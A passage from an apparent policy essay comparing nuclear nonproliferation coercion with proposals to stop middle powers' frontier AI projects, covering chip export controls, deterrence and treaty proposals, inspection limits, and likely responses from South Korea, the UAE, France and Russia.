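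This was successful compellence, since China's threat made the United States undo something it had begun. The success was limited, because the main chip controls stayed in place. The United States added the remote-access rule days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026. China said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but a week later it extended its suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027.

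Such short extensions keep the threat available. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had suspended only the measures aimed at the United States, and had kept its licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military. China and the United States can now each interrupt the other's supply of something it badly needs. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan could do that to the United States in the 1970s, and few middle powers could today. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea control chokepoints of their own, but they all depend on the United States for defence.

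### Middle powers and frontier models

These measures concern who receives chips and whose equipment those recipients use. None required a middle power to abandon a frontier model, and the United States has supplied several national AI projects. Gupta reports that India's government programme had deployed more than 38,000 AI processors, all of them foreign, and that South Korea's project to build its own models runs on Nvidia chips.

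G42's case is therefore only partial evidence of how a middle power would respond to a demand to stop an AI project. Giving up Huawei got the company more of what it needed to build advanced AI. A government that gave up a frontier model would lose the project itself, and offering it chips in return would make little sense.

One part of the November 2026 rule affects whether a middle power could escape American control by designing its own chips. Foundries such as TSMC now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The requirement is mainly meant to keep foundries from unknowingly making chips for China, but it would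 also let the United States delay a partner's attempt to replace Nvidia, before that partner had any chips of its own.

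## Proposals to deter AI projects, and where the nuclear comparison fails

Several researchers have proposed going beyond the chip rules and stopping AI projects directly, mostly because they fear superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. They draw heavily on nuclear history but disagree about who should threaten whom.

### Plans led by the great powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one superpower seemed close to building a superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They would therefore sabotage the project, covertly at first and by physical attack only as a last resort. Each superpower would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,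 and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. Delaney therefore restates their argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as claims about what governments will do.

The strategy also includes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium and keep the weights of dangerous models from leaking. The targets are terrorists and "small pariah states". A country such as France or South Korea is neither a superpower nor a pariah, so neither half of the strategy is aimed at it. A superpower might still decide that such a country's project was intolerable, but few middle powers could sabotage a superpower's project in return, so the threat would be ordinary, one-sided compellence.

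Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that need regular authorisation to keep working. This would give the seller leverage close to that of a fuel supplier over a reactor operator.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the superpowers stop as well. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would require approval for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and ban those above 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth of California's legal threshold. At the rate used earlier, about 290 H100s costing under $9 million could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, so the ban would cover many projects that are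 not considered frontier AI.

Third countries could join the treaty and keep their AI chips under continuous inspection. Those that stayed out could not buy chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If they still pursued superintelligence, they would face sanctions and eventually attempts to disrupt the work.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, the two great powers could not stop for long without controlling the middle powers too.

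*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a similar agreement but offers members technical help with managing their AI systems. Its members would also restrict sales of advanced hardware to outsiders. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" adds a promise to share AI's benefits widely, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history.

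### A plan for middle powers to restrain the great powers

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed that middle powers act together to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Their plan includes threatening to sabotage the digital infrastructure of a superpower that refuses, even if it is an ally. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says they are honest about what such a campaign would take. But he sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because defying foreign demands would be popular at home and strategically important.

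His objection seems right for most middle powers. In the successful nuclear cases, a state put pressure on countries that depended on it, whereas this plan would have countries that rely on the United States for defence, chips and cloud computing threaten the United States. Iran imposed heavy costs on the United States by closing the Strait of Hormuz, but it was already at war and had no American protection to lose.

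### Would anyone carry out the threats?

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections to deterrence by sabotage. AI also advances through better algorithms and hardware, which do not depend on large data centres in known places, so sabotage could delay progress but probably not end it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will lead rivals to inspect each other's projects.

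A more serious objection is the risk of escalation. If AI projects became hard to disrupt covertly, a government could stop one only by attacking it openly, and it might do so because it was wrong about what a data centre contained. Between nuclear powers, such an attack could lead to nuclear war. A middle power without nuclear weapons could not escalate that far, so a superpower might be more willing to attack it. But the middle power might have a nuclear-armed protector or some other way to retaliate.

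Deterrence also requires both sides to believe that others find the project intolerable. After 1945 nobody needed convincing that an atomic bomb was dangerous, but a middle power's government might sincerely regard its AI model as a commercial product and dismiss the threat as a trade dispute.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether. It could allow more time for safety research, and they think it deserves consideration if a catastrophe or domination by one country seems close. They prefer enforceable agreements, which would stop careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones.

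In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries that leaders may be unwilling to enforce an agreement, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably also punish violators. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt this, since American presidents who sincerely opposed the spread of nuclear weapons still waived the penalties on Pakistan.

He also thinks governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If great powers discussed a ban for years without adopting it, the world could therefore end up with more untracked chips than if nobody had proposed it.

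### When signatories could leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines China and the members of NATO signing an agreement to cap training compute. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A middle power might find a fixed term easier to accept than a permanent ban. West Germany got an initial term of 25 years written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran's main enrichment limits were due to last 15 years.

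Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, one month more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. He bases the notice period on the case of an outsider that has just obtained enough chips to match the signatories' largest permitted training run. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would still have time to stay ahead.

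The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's bomb, but under Finke's agreement a single middle power catching up in AI might give the great powers a reason to leave. A holdout would therefore have considerable bargaining power, and the signatories would have a strong motive to coerce it early.

### What inspectors could see

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. Even a training run at California's threshold would draw about 40 megawatts by the earlier estimate, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared sites easily. But satellites cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

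Scher and colleagues think inspectors could distinguish training a model from running a finished one, partly because training currently needs much faster connections between chips. The inspectors would need continuous access to the site, since the owners could probably defeat today's remote monitoring. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, but no comparable system exists for AI.

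A secret AI project's staff might give it away more readily than its buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without being noticed. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Chang Hsien-yi was such a whistleblower in Taiwan's nuclear programme.

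Inspection would be weakest once a model was finished. Libya could hand over its centrifuges, but Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem, because ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips. A coercer that acted after that point would have to accept the target's word or keep monitoring every computer that could run the model.

### No agreed forbidden step

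A demand to cancel a reprocessing plant concerns one discrete act. Nuclear inspectors can also measure progress towards a bomb in kilograms of plutonium or percentages of uranium-235, but AI has no such physical marker. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely wait for a model to meet that definition.

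They therefore use training compute as a substitute. Under their draft, other members would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. That gives a coercer a clear threshold, but there is no natural place to set it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the threshold for the proposed ban. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to identify a point of no return beforehand, and concludes that governments should act early.

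The limit would also have to fall as training became more efficient, so a project that was legal one year might be illegal the next. This makes assurance harder, because a government that gave up its largest model would have good reason to expect a demand for the next largest, much as Iran faced further demands after the 2015 deal.

### Civilian uses, private builders and the missing treaty

In the nuclear cases, a coercer could usually offer a state civilian technology in exchange for giving up the military part. The United States, for example, wanted South Korea to have reactors without a reprocessing plant. A single general-purpose AI model, however, may help to develop drugs, write software and attack computer networks, so a government that gave it up would lose much of the economic value along with the danger.

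Scher and colleagues try to restore the distinction by permitting existing models and encouraging narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. This offer would be quite valuable at first, but it would become less attractive if countries outside the agreement kept improving their general models.

Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas in the nuclear cases governments decided to seek the bomb and companies such as Saint-Gobain and Siemens sold equipment. A company may be easier to coerce than a state because it needs chips, customers and foreign investors, as G42 did. It also does not fear being overthrown, and usually cares less about national pride. But its staff can move abroad, and its government can plausibly deny ordering the project.

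A coercer may also mistake a private company's work for its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Another government could similarly treat a middle power's commercial laboratory as a weapons programme.

No treaty obliges a middle power to stop an AI project. When a target had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States could present its demands as enforcing a promise. The treaty was not essential, though, since the United States also pressed South Korea over a plant that the treaty allowed, and Israel before the treaty existed. Legitimacy probably matters most for getting other suppliers to help, since Canada and France could justify their pressure on South Korea by pointing to a widely shared rule.

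Scher and colleagues' draft would create a rule, but it would also penalize countries that had never accepted it. They justify this by arguing that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that doubted the danger would see two great powers restricting what it could compute.

Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful because it can show which policies are unlikely to work for AI, and why. That seems a reasonable defence of studying the nuclear cases, but it does not justify copying the methods used in them.

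### Published weights and cheaper training

A country can now obtain a capable AI model without building one, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a single disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one may take only a few.

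Published AI model weights are a finished product, and their developer cannot recall them. The nuclear black market offered nothing equivalent, since the bomb design that Libya bought was useless without enriched uranium.

How much this weakens denial depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models, so the lag for freely available models may be similar. A coercer that cut off a middle power's chips might therefore stop it from building frontier models but leave it with models less than a year behind them.

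Open models may also make coercion less necessary, because a country that can download a good model has less reason to spend billions training its own. But a downloaded model would not satisfy a government that feared depending on foreign developers for the next version, and a shortage of chips would limit how many people could use the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree to ban the publication of models as capable as expert virologists, since terrorists could use them to make pathogens. Nearly every capable developer's government would need to take part, because one company publishing one such model would be enough to defeat the agreement.

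The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by between threefold and sixtyfold each year according to estimates collected by Barnett. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years, and the number of H100s needed to train it in 100 days would fall from about 29,000 to 290. At the fast end, the same drop would take less than 14 months.

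This matters most if the coercer fears a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, because more and more countries and companies could reach it. If the coercer mainly wants to stay ahead, denying chips can work for longer, because cheaper training also helps the coercer's own developers.

The draft treaty would eventually fail to control small clusters, because it leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a group would need about five years to reach the banned amount of training. But if training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same group could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. Spreading the training across many small sites could shorten this further.

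Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and chips. The United States made a similar demand about Taiwan's scientists in 1978, but it covered a small group at known institutes. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and much of what they know is already public.

### A coercer that is building the same thing

The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when it told South Korea not to build any. South Korean officials complained less about the American arsenal than about Japan's reprocessing plant, which suggests that a middle power may tolerate a great power's privileges more easily than those of a similar country. If Washington let Britain but not South Korea train a frontier model, South Koreans might resent Britain's exemption more than America's.

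But a great power still racing to build more advanced AI is in a weaker position than an established nuclear power. It would be telling others that the technology is too dangerous for them while spending enormous sums to get it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing convinces rivals they must race too. A middle power might draw the same conclusion from a demand to stop.

A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not accept AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

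The draft halt avoids the worst of this problem because it also binds the United States and China. The two countries would still run the agreement, each with a veto over its technical body, and they would keep the most advanced companies. Finke points out that without a shared way to shut down each other's chips, little more than reputation would make the great powers comply with such a deal.

### What could replace the nuclear umbrella?

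American protection gave South Korea and West Germany some of the security a bomb would have provided. The closest equivalent in AI might be guaranteed access to the best models. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes an option in which a middle power commits fully to one superpower's AI systems in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Forethought, another research organisation, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and build up industries that complement it, such as robots and semiconductors. It does not recommend that they develop their own frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

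Access would meet the economic reason for a national project, but it would be less convincing as protection because the supplier could withdraw it at any time. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that allies should be able to disable American data centres if the United States cut them off. Leicht's objection applies here too, since a country that would not let others dictate its AI policy would hardly agree to let them disable its data centres.

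A less drastic guarantee would be to store a copy of the model in the ally's own data centre. The United States did something comparable when it stationed nuclear weapons in West Germany. The ally could keep using the model after a quarrel with the supplier, though it would soon need newer versions. The supplier would have to accept a greater risk of theft, and might refuse to do this for its most capable models.

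The nuclear umbrella also protected allies mainly from other countries, but with superintelligence, a middle power might fear the patron itself. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. An ally would then depend on the goodwill of a country that no longer needed it.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They focus on adversaries, who might otherwise start a war to prevent American dominance, but allies would have much the same difficulty trusting such a promise. A promise backed by America's reputation may mean little once the United States is strong enough to ignore its reputation. American voters might not punish a president who broke it, and a later president might have different aims, as Iran feared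 in 2021.

They prefer, where possible, measures that would make the harmful act difficult or impossible. The ideas they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide a model's behaviour, and limiting how officials may use it. They think reassurance would be very hard if everyone knew that the United States alone was about to gain overwhelming power. They think it would be easier if adversaries doubted this, because the reassurance would then only have to make a preventive war look like the worse choice.

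Patell and Guest note that an adversary might expect to catch up eventually, so an American promise would only have to last until then. A middle power that had given up its project, dispersed its researchers and stopped buying chips could not expect to catch up, so it would need the promise to hold under every later president. It would have more to lose from a broken promise and less reason to think the promise would be kept. Under the inequality used earlier, the coercer would therefore have to threaten a much larger punishment.

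## Four present-day AI programmes judged by the nuclear record

Suppose the United States told a middle power never to train an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to let foreign inspectors into its large data centres. No government is publicly known to have made this demand of another, but the nuclear cases suggest how four very different states might respond. South Korea is a treaty ally. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) relies on American protection without a mutual defence treaty. France is an ally with its own nuclear weapons, and Russia is an adversary under sanctions.

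None of the four programmes seems to have trained a model that large, so the limit would deter them from something they have not yet done, while inspection would compel them to open buildings that are now closed. If Schelling was right that compelling is harder than deterring, they would accept the limit more readily than the inspectors.

The company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, which roughly measures how good an AI model is. It changed the tests in autumn 2026 and scores fell, so August scores can't be compared with October ones.

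### South Korea

In 2025 South Korea's government started a project to develop models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. By August 2026 it had cut the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up that was eliminated, had the highest-scoring entry, at 47 on the index. That placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The best South Korean model was 19 points behind the world leader in January and 16 behind in August, according to 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*.

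It is hard to tell how much the government would mind a limit on training. It dropped Motif despite its high score because the model did worse on practical usefulness, which suggests that rank is not the government's main concern. But in January it had also dropped Naver Cloud, once a favourite, for adapting foreign models instead of training its own (The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). LG also wants a top-class model, and its research co-director called a much larger model an unavoidable strategic choice in an interview (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*).

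South Korea's models are still well below the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Solar Open2 250B*, the technical description of Upstage's latest model, reports about 12 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text and two million hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The model uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters for each token. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The chip time suggests a higher figure, nearly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, if a B200 does twice the useful work of an H100. Upstage would need between 17 and 93 times as much computation to reach the limit.

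However, both estimates put the model above the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. If the great powers chose that limit, they would be asking South Korea to give up something it had already built and published, and Schelling's reasons for expecting resistance would apply in full.

The government lends the teams chips, and is raising the number from about 768 B200s to about 1,000. These figures are probably per team, since 768 chips would take 108 days to supply Upstage's two million chip-hours. A thousand B200s would take about four years to reach the limit. But in October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies, which could together reach the limit in less than a week. The government has also budgeted about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in 2026, so public money is not a serious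 obstacle.

The United States could obstruct those deliveries quickly. Until November 2026, its regulations formally required a licence to sell the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department chose not to enforce this for most allies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). The November rule went back to a list of destinations, which leaves out South Korea and France. But the rule added five countries at three days' notice, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes. South Korea could be added just as suddenly.

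South Korea could retaliate, which Park Chung-hee had no good way to do in 1975. Nvidia needs South Korean high-bandwidth memory for its AI processors, and an embargo would hurt American AI companies within months. It would also hurt South Korea, which gets about a quarter of its export earnings from chips, and anger the United States, which defends it against North Korea. South Korea's memory exports would probably be more useful for negotiating better terms than for refusing outright.

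South Korea's science ministry says that other countries are starting to treat AI models as strategic security assets, and it is discussing new support for a top-class Korean model in response. Park sought a bomb because he doubted that American protection would last, and a demand to stop work on the Korean model could similarly strengthen the ministry's worry. South Korea would want a firm promise of access to American models, but it has reason to be cautious about such a promise while its submarine and enrichment deal with the United States is stalled over investment.

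South Korea's own experience in 1975 is the closest precedent, and I think the country would probably accept a limit again. An elected government would not expect to be overthrown for complying, and no South Korean model is yet close to the frontier. Exempting Japan would cause the same resentment that Japan's reprocessing plant did. The precedent is weakest on the American side, because Washington could then withhold financing for the Kori-2 reactor without risking any supply it needed, which is not true of its position today.

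### The United Arab Emirates

In September 2026 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. The university published the weights, code and training data for anyone to use, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The largest model scored 47 on the day of its release, 30 points more than its predecessor (24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026)), which put it level with Motif's model.

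Its score later fell to 31, presumably because of the new tests (Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57, apparently on the same version (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Mistral Small 4*). The UAE is therefore well behind the frontier, but it has caught up quickly with richer research countries.

The UAE will soon have far more computing power on its territory than it needs to reach the limit. In May 2025 the UAE and U.S. presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1 of new* (2025) called the largest such project outside the United States. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still due that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export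 AI Services as Abu Dhabi*. At the earlier estimate of 40 megawatts for 100 days, 200 megawatts of even 2022 chips could complete a run at the limit in about 20 days.

Much of this power belongs to American companies or depends on them. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) points out that AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approval as Nvidia's. G42's subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, which an American court could shut down. The institute that made K2 Horizon has a laboratory in Silicon Valley, so American law could reach some of its researchers too.

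Inspection would be easier in the UAE than in the other three countries. Jesse Marks, who runs an advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. The American cloud companies in Abu Dhabi could therefore do some of the inspection work that American scientists did in Taiwan's laboratories. But Emirati officials are interested in "digital embassies", servers abroad that the host country is not allowed to examine. Estonia has kept copies of government databases in Luxembourg on these terms since 2019. An embassy's server room would be much too small to train a frontier model, but other governments might claim the same immunity for larger sites.

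The UAE has needed American protection more since the war with Iran began. In March attacks struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and six months later Amazon said it could not recover data stored in only one of its zones there. The United States has called the UAE a Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status shared only with India, but that does not oblige it to fight for the UAE. The ruling families have more to fear from Iran than from Washington. Like Chun Doo-hwan, they need something the United States can provide, so insecurity would probably make them more willing to comply.

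The UAE could withhold money and military bases. Its AI investment fund, MGX, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February and has also backed OpenAI and xAI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining another OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Other investors might replace that money, since each Gulf shareholder owns less than 5 per cent of Anthropic. Bases near Iran would be harder to replace during a war. The United States tolerated Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s for a similar reason.

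The April 2027 deadline for G42 to become an American company will test the relationship. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes a choice between keeping control of a national champion and keeping the chips. The political economist June Park thinks Abu Dhabi will try to keep its present status without restructuring the company.

American promises to the UAE may also depend on who governs in Washington. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Before the November elections they said they would investigate if they won Congress, and they won it. Emirati leaders could reasonably doubt that a deal with one administration would survive the next. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks a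 full reversal is unlikely, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depend on each other.

Taiwan after 1979 seems the best comparison for the UAE, since it too relied on American arms and technology without a treaty. Taiwan yielded to American pressure every time, and the UAE would probably yield as well if the United States pressed it. But Taiwan had little that Washington badly needed, while the UAE has bases and capital. An American government that wanted both might never threaten the UAE.

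### France

France's leading AI company is Mistral, founded in 2023. Its Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on the newer index in late October, according to Raschka (2026), who keeps a public catalogue of language models. That is below K2 Horizon's 31, if both scores come from the same version of the index. France is therefore further from the frontier than Mistral's reputation might suggest, and a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would not stop anything France is known to be doing now.

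The company could reach the limit fairly soon. In June 2025 it announced a French data centre with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, enough to reach it in about 80 days if each chip does twice the work of an H100. France has plenty of electricity for more data centres. In 2024 it exported a net 89 terawatt-hours, enough to run ten one-gigawatt centres all year.

The French state provides less of the money. The public investment bank Bpifrance owns a stake in Mistral, but the Dutch company ASML has been the largest shareholder since 2025, and Nvidia and American venture capital firms have also invested. Nearly all of the €109 billion of AI investment that President Macron announced in February 2025 was private or foreign, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE.

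On chips alone, France today looks closer to South Korea in 1975 than to France in 1960. Unlike de Gaulle's bomb programme, Mistral depends on an American supplier, Nvidia. If the United States refused Mistral new chips, the company would have to buy from Huawei, which can't meet demand in China, or wait years for a European substitute.

But France has much less to fear from American threats to the rest of the relationship. It has its own nuclear deterrent and no American garrison to lose, and the United States buys only about 8 per cent of its exported goods. The European Union, which sets trade policy for all its members, can also retaliate on France's behalf. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on France and seven other European countries in a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within a week. A French president would probably find a tariff threat over AI no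 more believable, and might gain votes by defying it.

France would probably refuse a purely American demand but might accept one from Europe. EU law already requires French companies to evaluate their models, a binding duty that Schwab and colleagues found in none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU. West Germany found the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to accept once European inspectors could do the checking, and France might likewise find an inspectorate in Brussels easier to accept.

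For France, trust in American promises matters more than regime insecurity, which is barely a factor because no French government would expect a foreign power to overthrow it for training an AI model. France built its own bomb partly because it doubted that the United States would risk American cities to defend Paris, and it could as easily doubt a promise of permanent access to American AI. If France limited its own models, it would have to rely on that promise, and Gaullist policy has tried to avoid such dependence since 1958.

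### Russia

Sber, Russia's largest bank, is majority-owned by the state and makes the country's best-known large model, GigaChat. The latest version, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, has 702 billion parameters, and Sber trained it on its own Christofari supercomputer, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. The index rates the model highly for national control, which is different from ability.

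Even a high estimate puts GigaChat's training compute below the limit. If all its parameters were active for every token, and Sber used as much text as Upstage did, training would have taken about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, half the limit. The real figure is probably much lower, because models of this size usually use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

The Christofari supercomputer is Russian-owned, but Russia still depends on foreign chips. The machine runs on Nvidia chips that Sber bought before the invasion of Ukraine, and Russian factories can't make anything comparable. The United States cut off sales of such chips to Russia in 2022, though traders have since smuggled in some servers through other countries. Russia is also under an American arms embargo, so the new limit on renting compute should apply to its companies too.

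The United States has therefore already used most of its economic leverage over Russia, and the two countries trade very little. It could offer to lift sanctions, but many of them concern Ukraine, and Russian leaders would expect those to remain whatever they did about AI. Iraq's leaders in the 1990s likewise expected sanctions to continue whether or not they cooperated with inspectors. Vladimir Putin also accuses Western governments of wanting to remove him. Inspectors inside Sber's data centres could see much Russian financial and government data.

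Russia still supplies much of the world's enriched uranium, which it could withhold, and it could refuse further nuclear arms control, but neither has much to do with AI. For years Russia and the United States inspected each other's missile bases. The visits stopped in 2020, and the treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026. Russia might consider mutual inspection of data centres for the same reason it once accepted mutual inspection of missiles, but it would be very unlikely to accept one-sided inspection.

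North Korea is the obvious political precedent for Russia, since both are under heavy sanctions, distrust American promises and depend on China. But North Korea had its own uranium and a working reactor before the pressure began, while Russia imports the essential equipment, as Libya did. Russia would probably reject the demand and still fail to train a model above the limit for some years. That would not show that coercion had worked, because the lack of chips would have kept Russia below the limit without any threat.

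### The judgements compared

| | South Korea | UAE | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the United States | High: chips, arms, exports | Very high: chips, arms, cloud companies | High for chips, modest otherwise | Low, because trade has already ended |
| Alliance | Mutual defence treaty, about 28,500 American troops | Defence partnership and bases, no treaty | NATO, with its own nuclear weapons | None |
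| Regime insecurity | Low | Moderate, mostly about Iran | Low | High |
| Stage of project | Several good models, far below the limit | One good model, large data centres under construction | Weaker models, chips on order | Large model, old or smuggled chips |
| Other suppliers | Few; some Korean AI chips | Huawei, at the risk of losing Nvidia | Few | China, which is short of chips itself |
| Trust in American promises | Fair, but falling | Fair, tied to one administration | Low | Very low |
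| What it could withhold | High-bandwidth memory | Bases and investment | European market access | Uranium fuel and arms control |
| Closest nuclear case | South Korea, 1975 | Taiwan after 1979 | France, 1958–66 | North Korea |
| Where the likeness breaks | It can now retaliate | The United States needs its bases | It has no chip supply of its own | It can't make the key equipment |
| Likely answer to an American demand | Yes, with guaranteed access to models | Yes, if Washington presses | No, unless Europe does the inspecting | No, but it stays below the limit anyway |
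| Evidence that would overturn this | It starts a run above the limit after a licence threat, or Washington backs down over memory | G42 refuses American terms in 2027 and still gets its chips | It admits American inspectors after a threat to its chip supply | It admits inspectors in return for sanctions relief, or trains a frontier model on Chinese chips |

I am most confident about Russia's refusal and least confident about South Korea, because that judgement relies on a precedent from 1975, when the country was far poorer and ruled by a general. The UAE judgement should be tested first, although G42's deadline concerns a company's ownership rather than a limit on training.

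All four judgements could also change with the size of the models. If a South Korean team had already trained a model above the limit, the government would be giving up something its companies were selling.

### A demand from China

China has less to withhold from most of these states. It buys about as much from South Korea as the United States does, and it supplies minerals that Korean chipmakers need, but it does not protect South Korea or sell it AI chips. China tried to coerce South Korea after the country agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system. It stopped group tours to South Korea and forced Lotte, the company that had provided the land, to close most of its shops in China. The number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017. South Korea kept the system, though it told China that it was not considering additional systems.

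A Chinese demand over AI might similarly win some reassurance about future plans without ending the project. South Korea could turn to the United States for chips and support, and the United States would have a reason to supply them. France could do the same. The UAE sells China a lot of oil, but other customers would buy it, and a Chinese threat might strengthen the UAE's case for more American chips.

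Only Russia would be in serious trouble. China is its largest trading partner and its only likely legal source of AI chips in quantity, and at the end of 2024 Putin told his government and Sber to work with China on AI. China could probably keep Russia below the limit just by declining to sell it chips, without a public ultimatum. Chinese leaders would do this only if they feared a Russian model more than a quarrel with Russia. They might not, since China needs Russia for other reasons and has never used its full leverage over North Korea.

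### A demand from both powers

Joint pressure from the United States and China would remove the alternative suppliers. South Korea, France and the UAE could no longer threaten to buy from Huawei, and Russia could no longer get from China what the United States denied it. France's willingness to give up its reprocessing sale mattered a great deal in 1975, and China's cooperation would have the same effect on a larger scale.

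In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and American satellites confirmed it. The two superpowers, along with Britain, France and West Germany, warned South Africa not to test. South Africa abandoned the site but went on to build six bombs in secret. Joint pressure on an AI project might similarly close a large data centre that satellites can see, while research continued at smaller sites.

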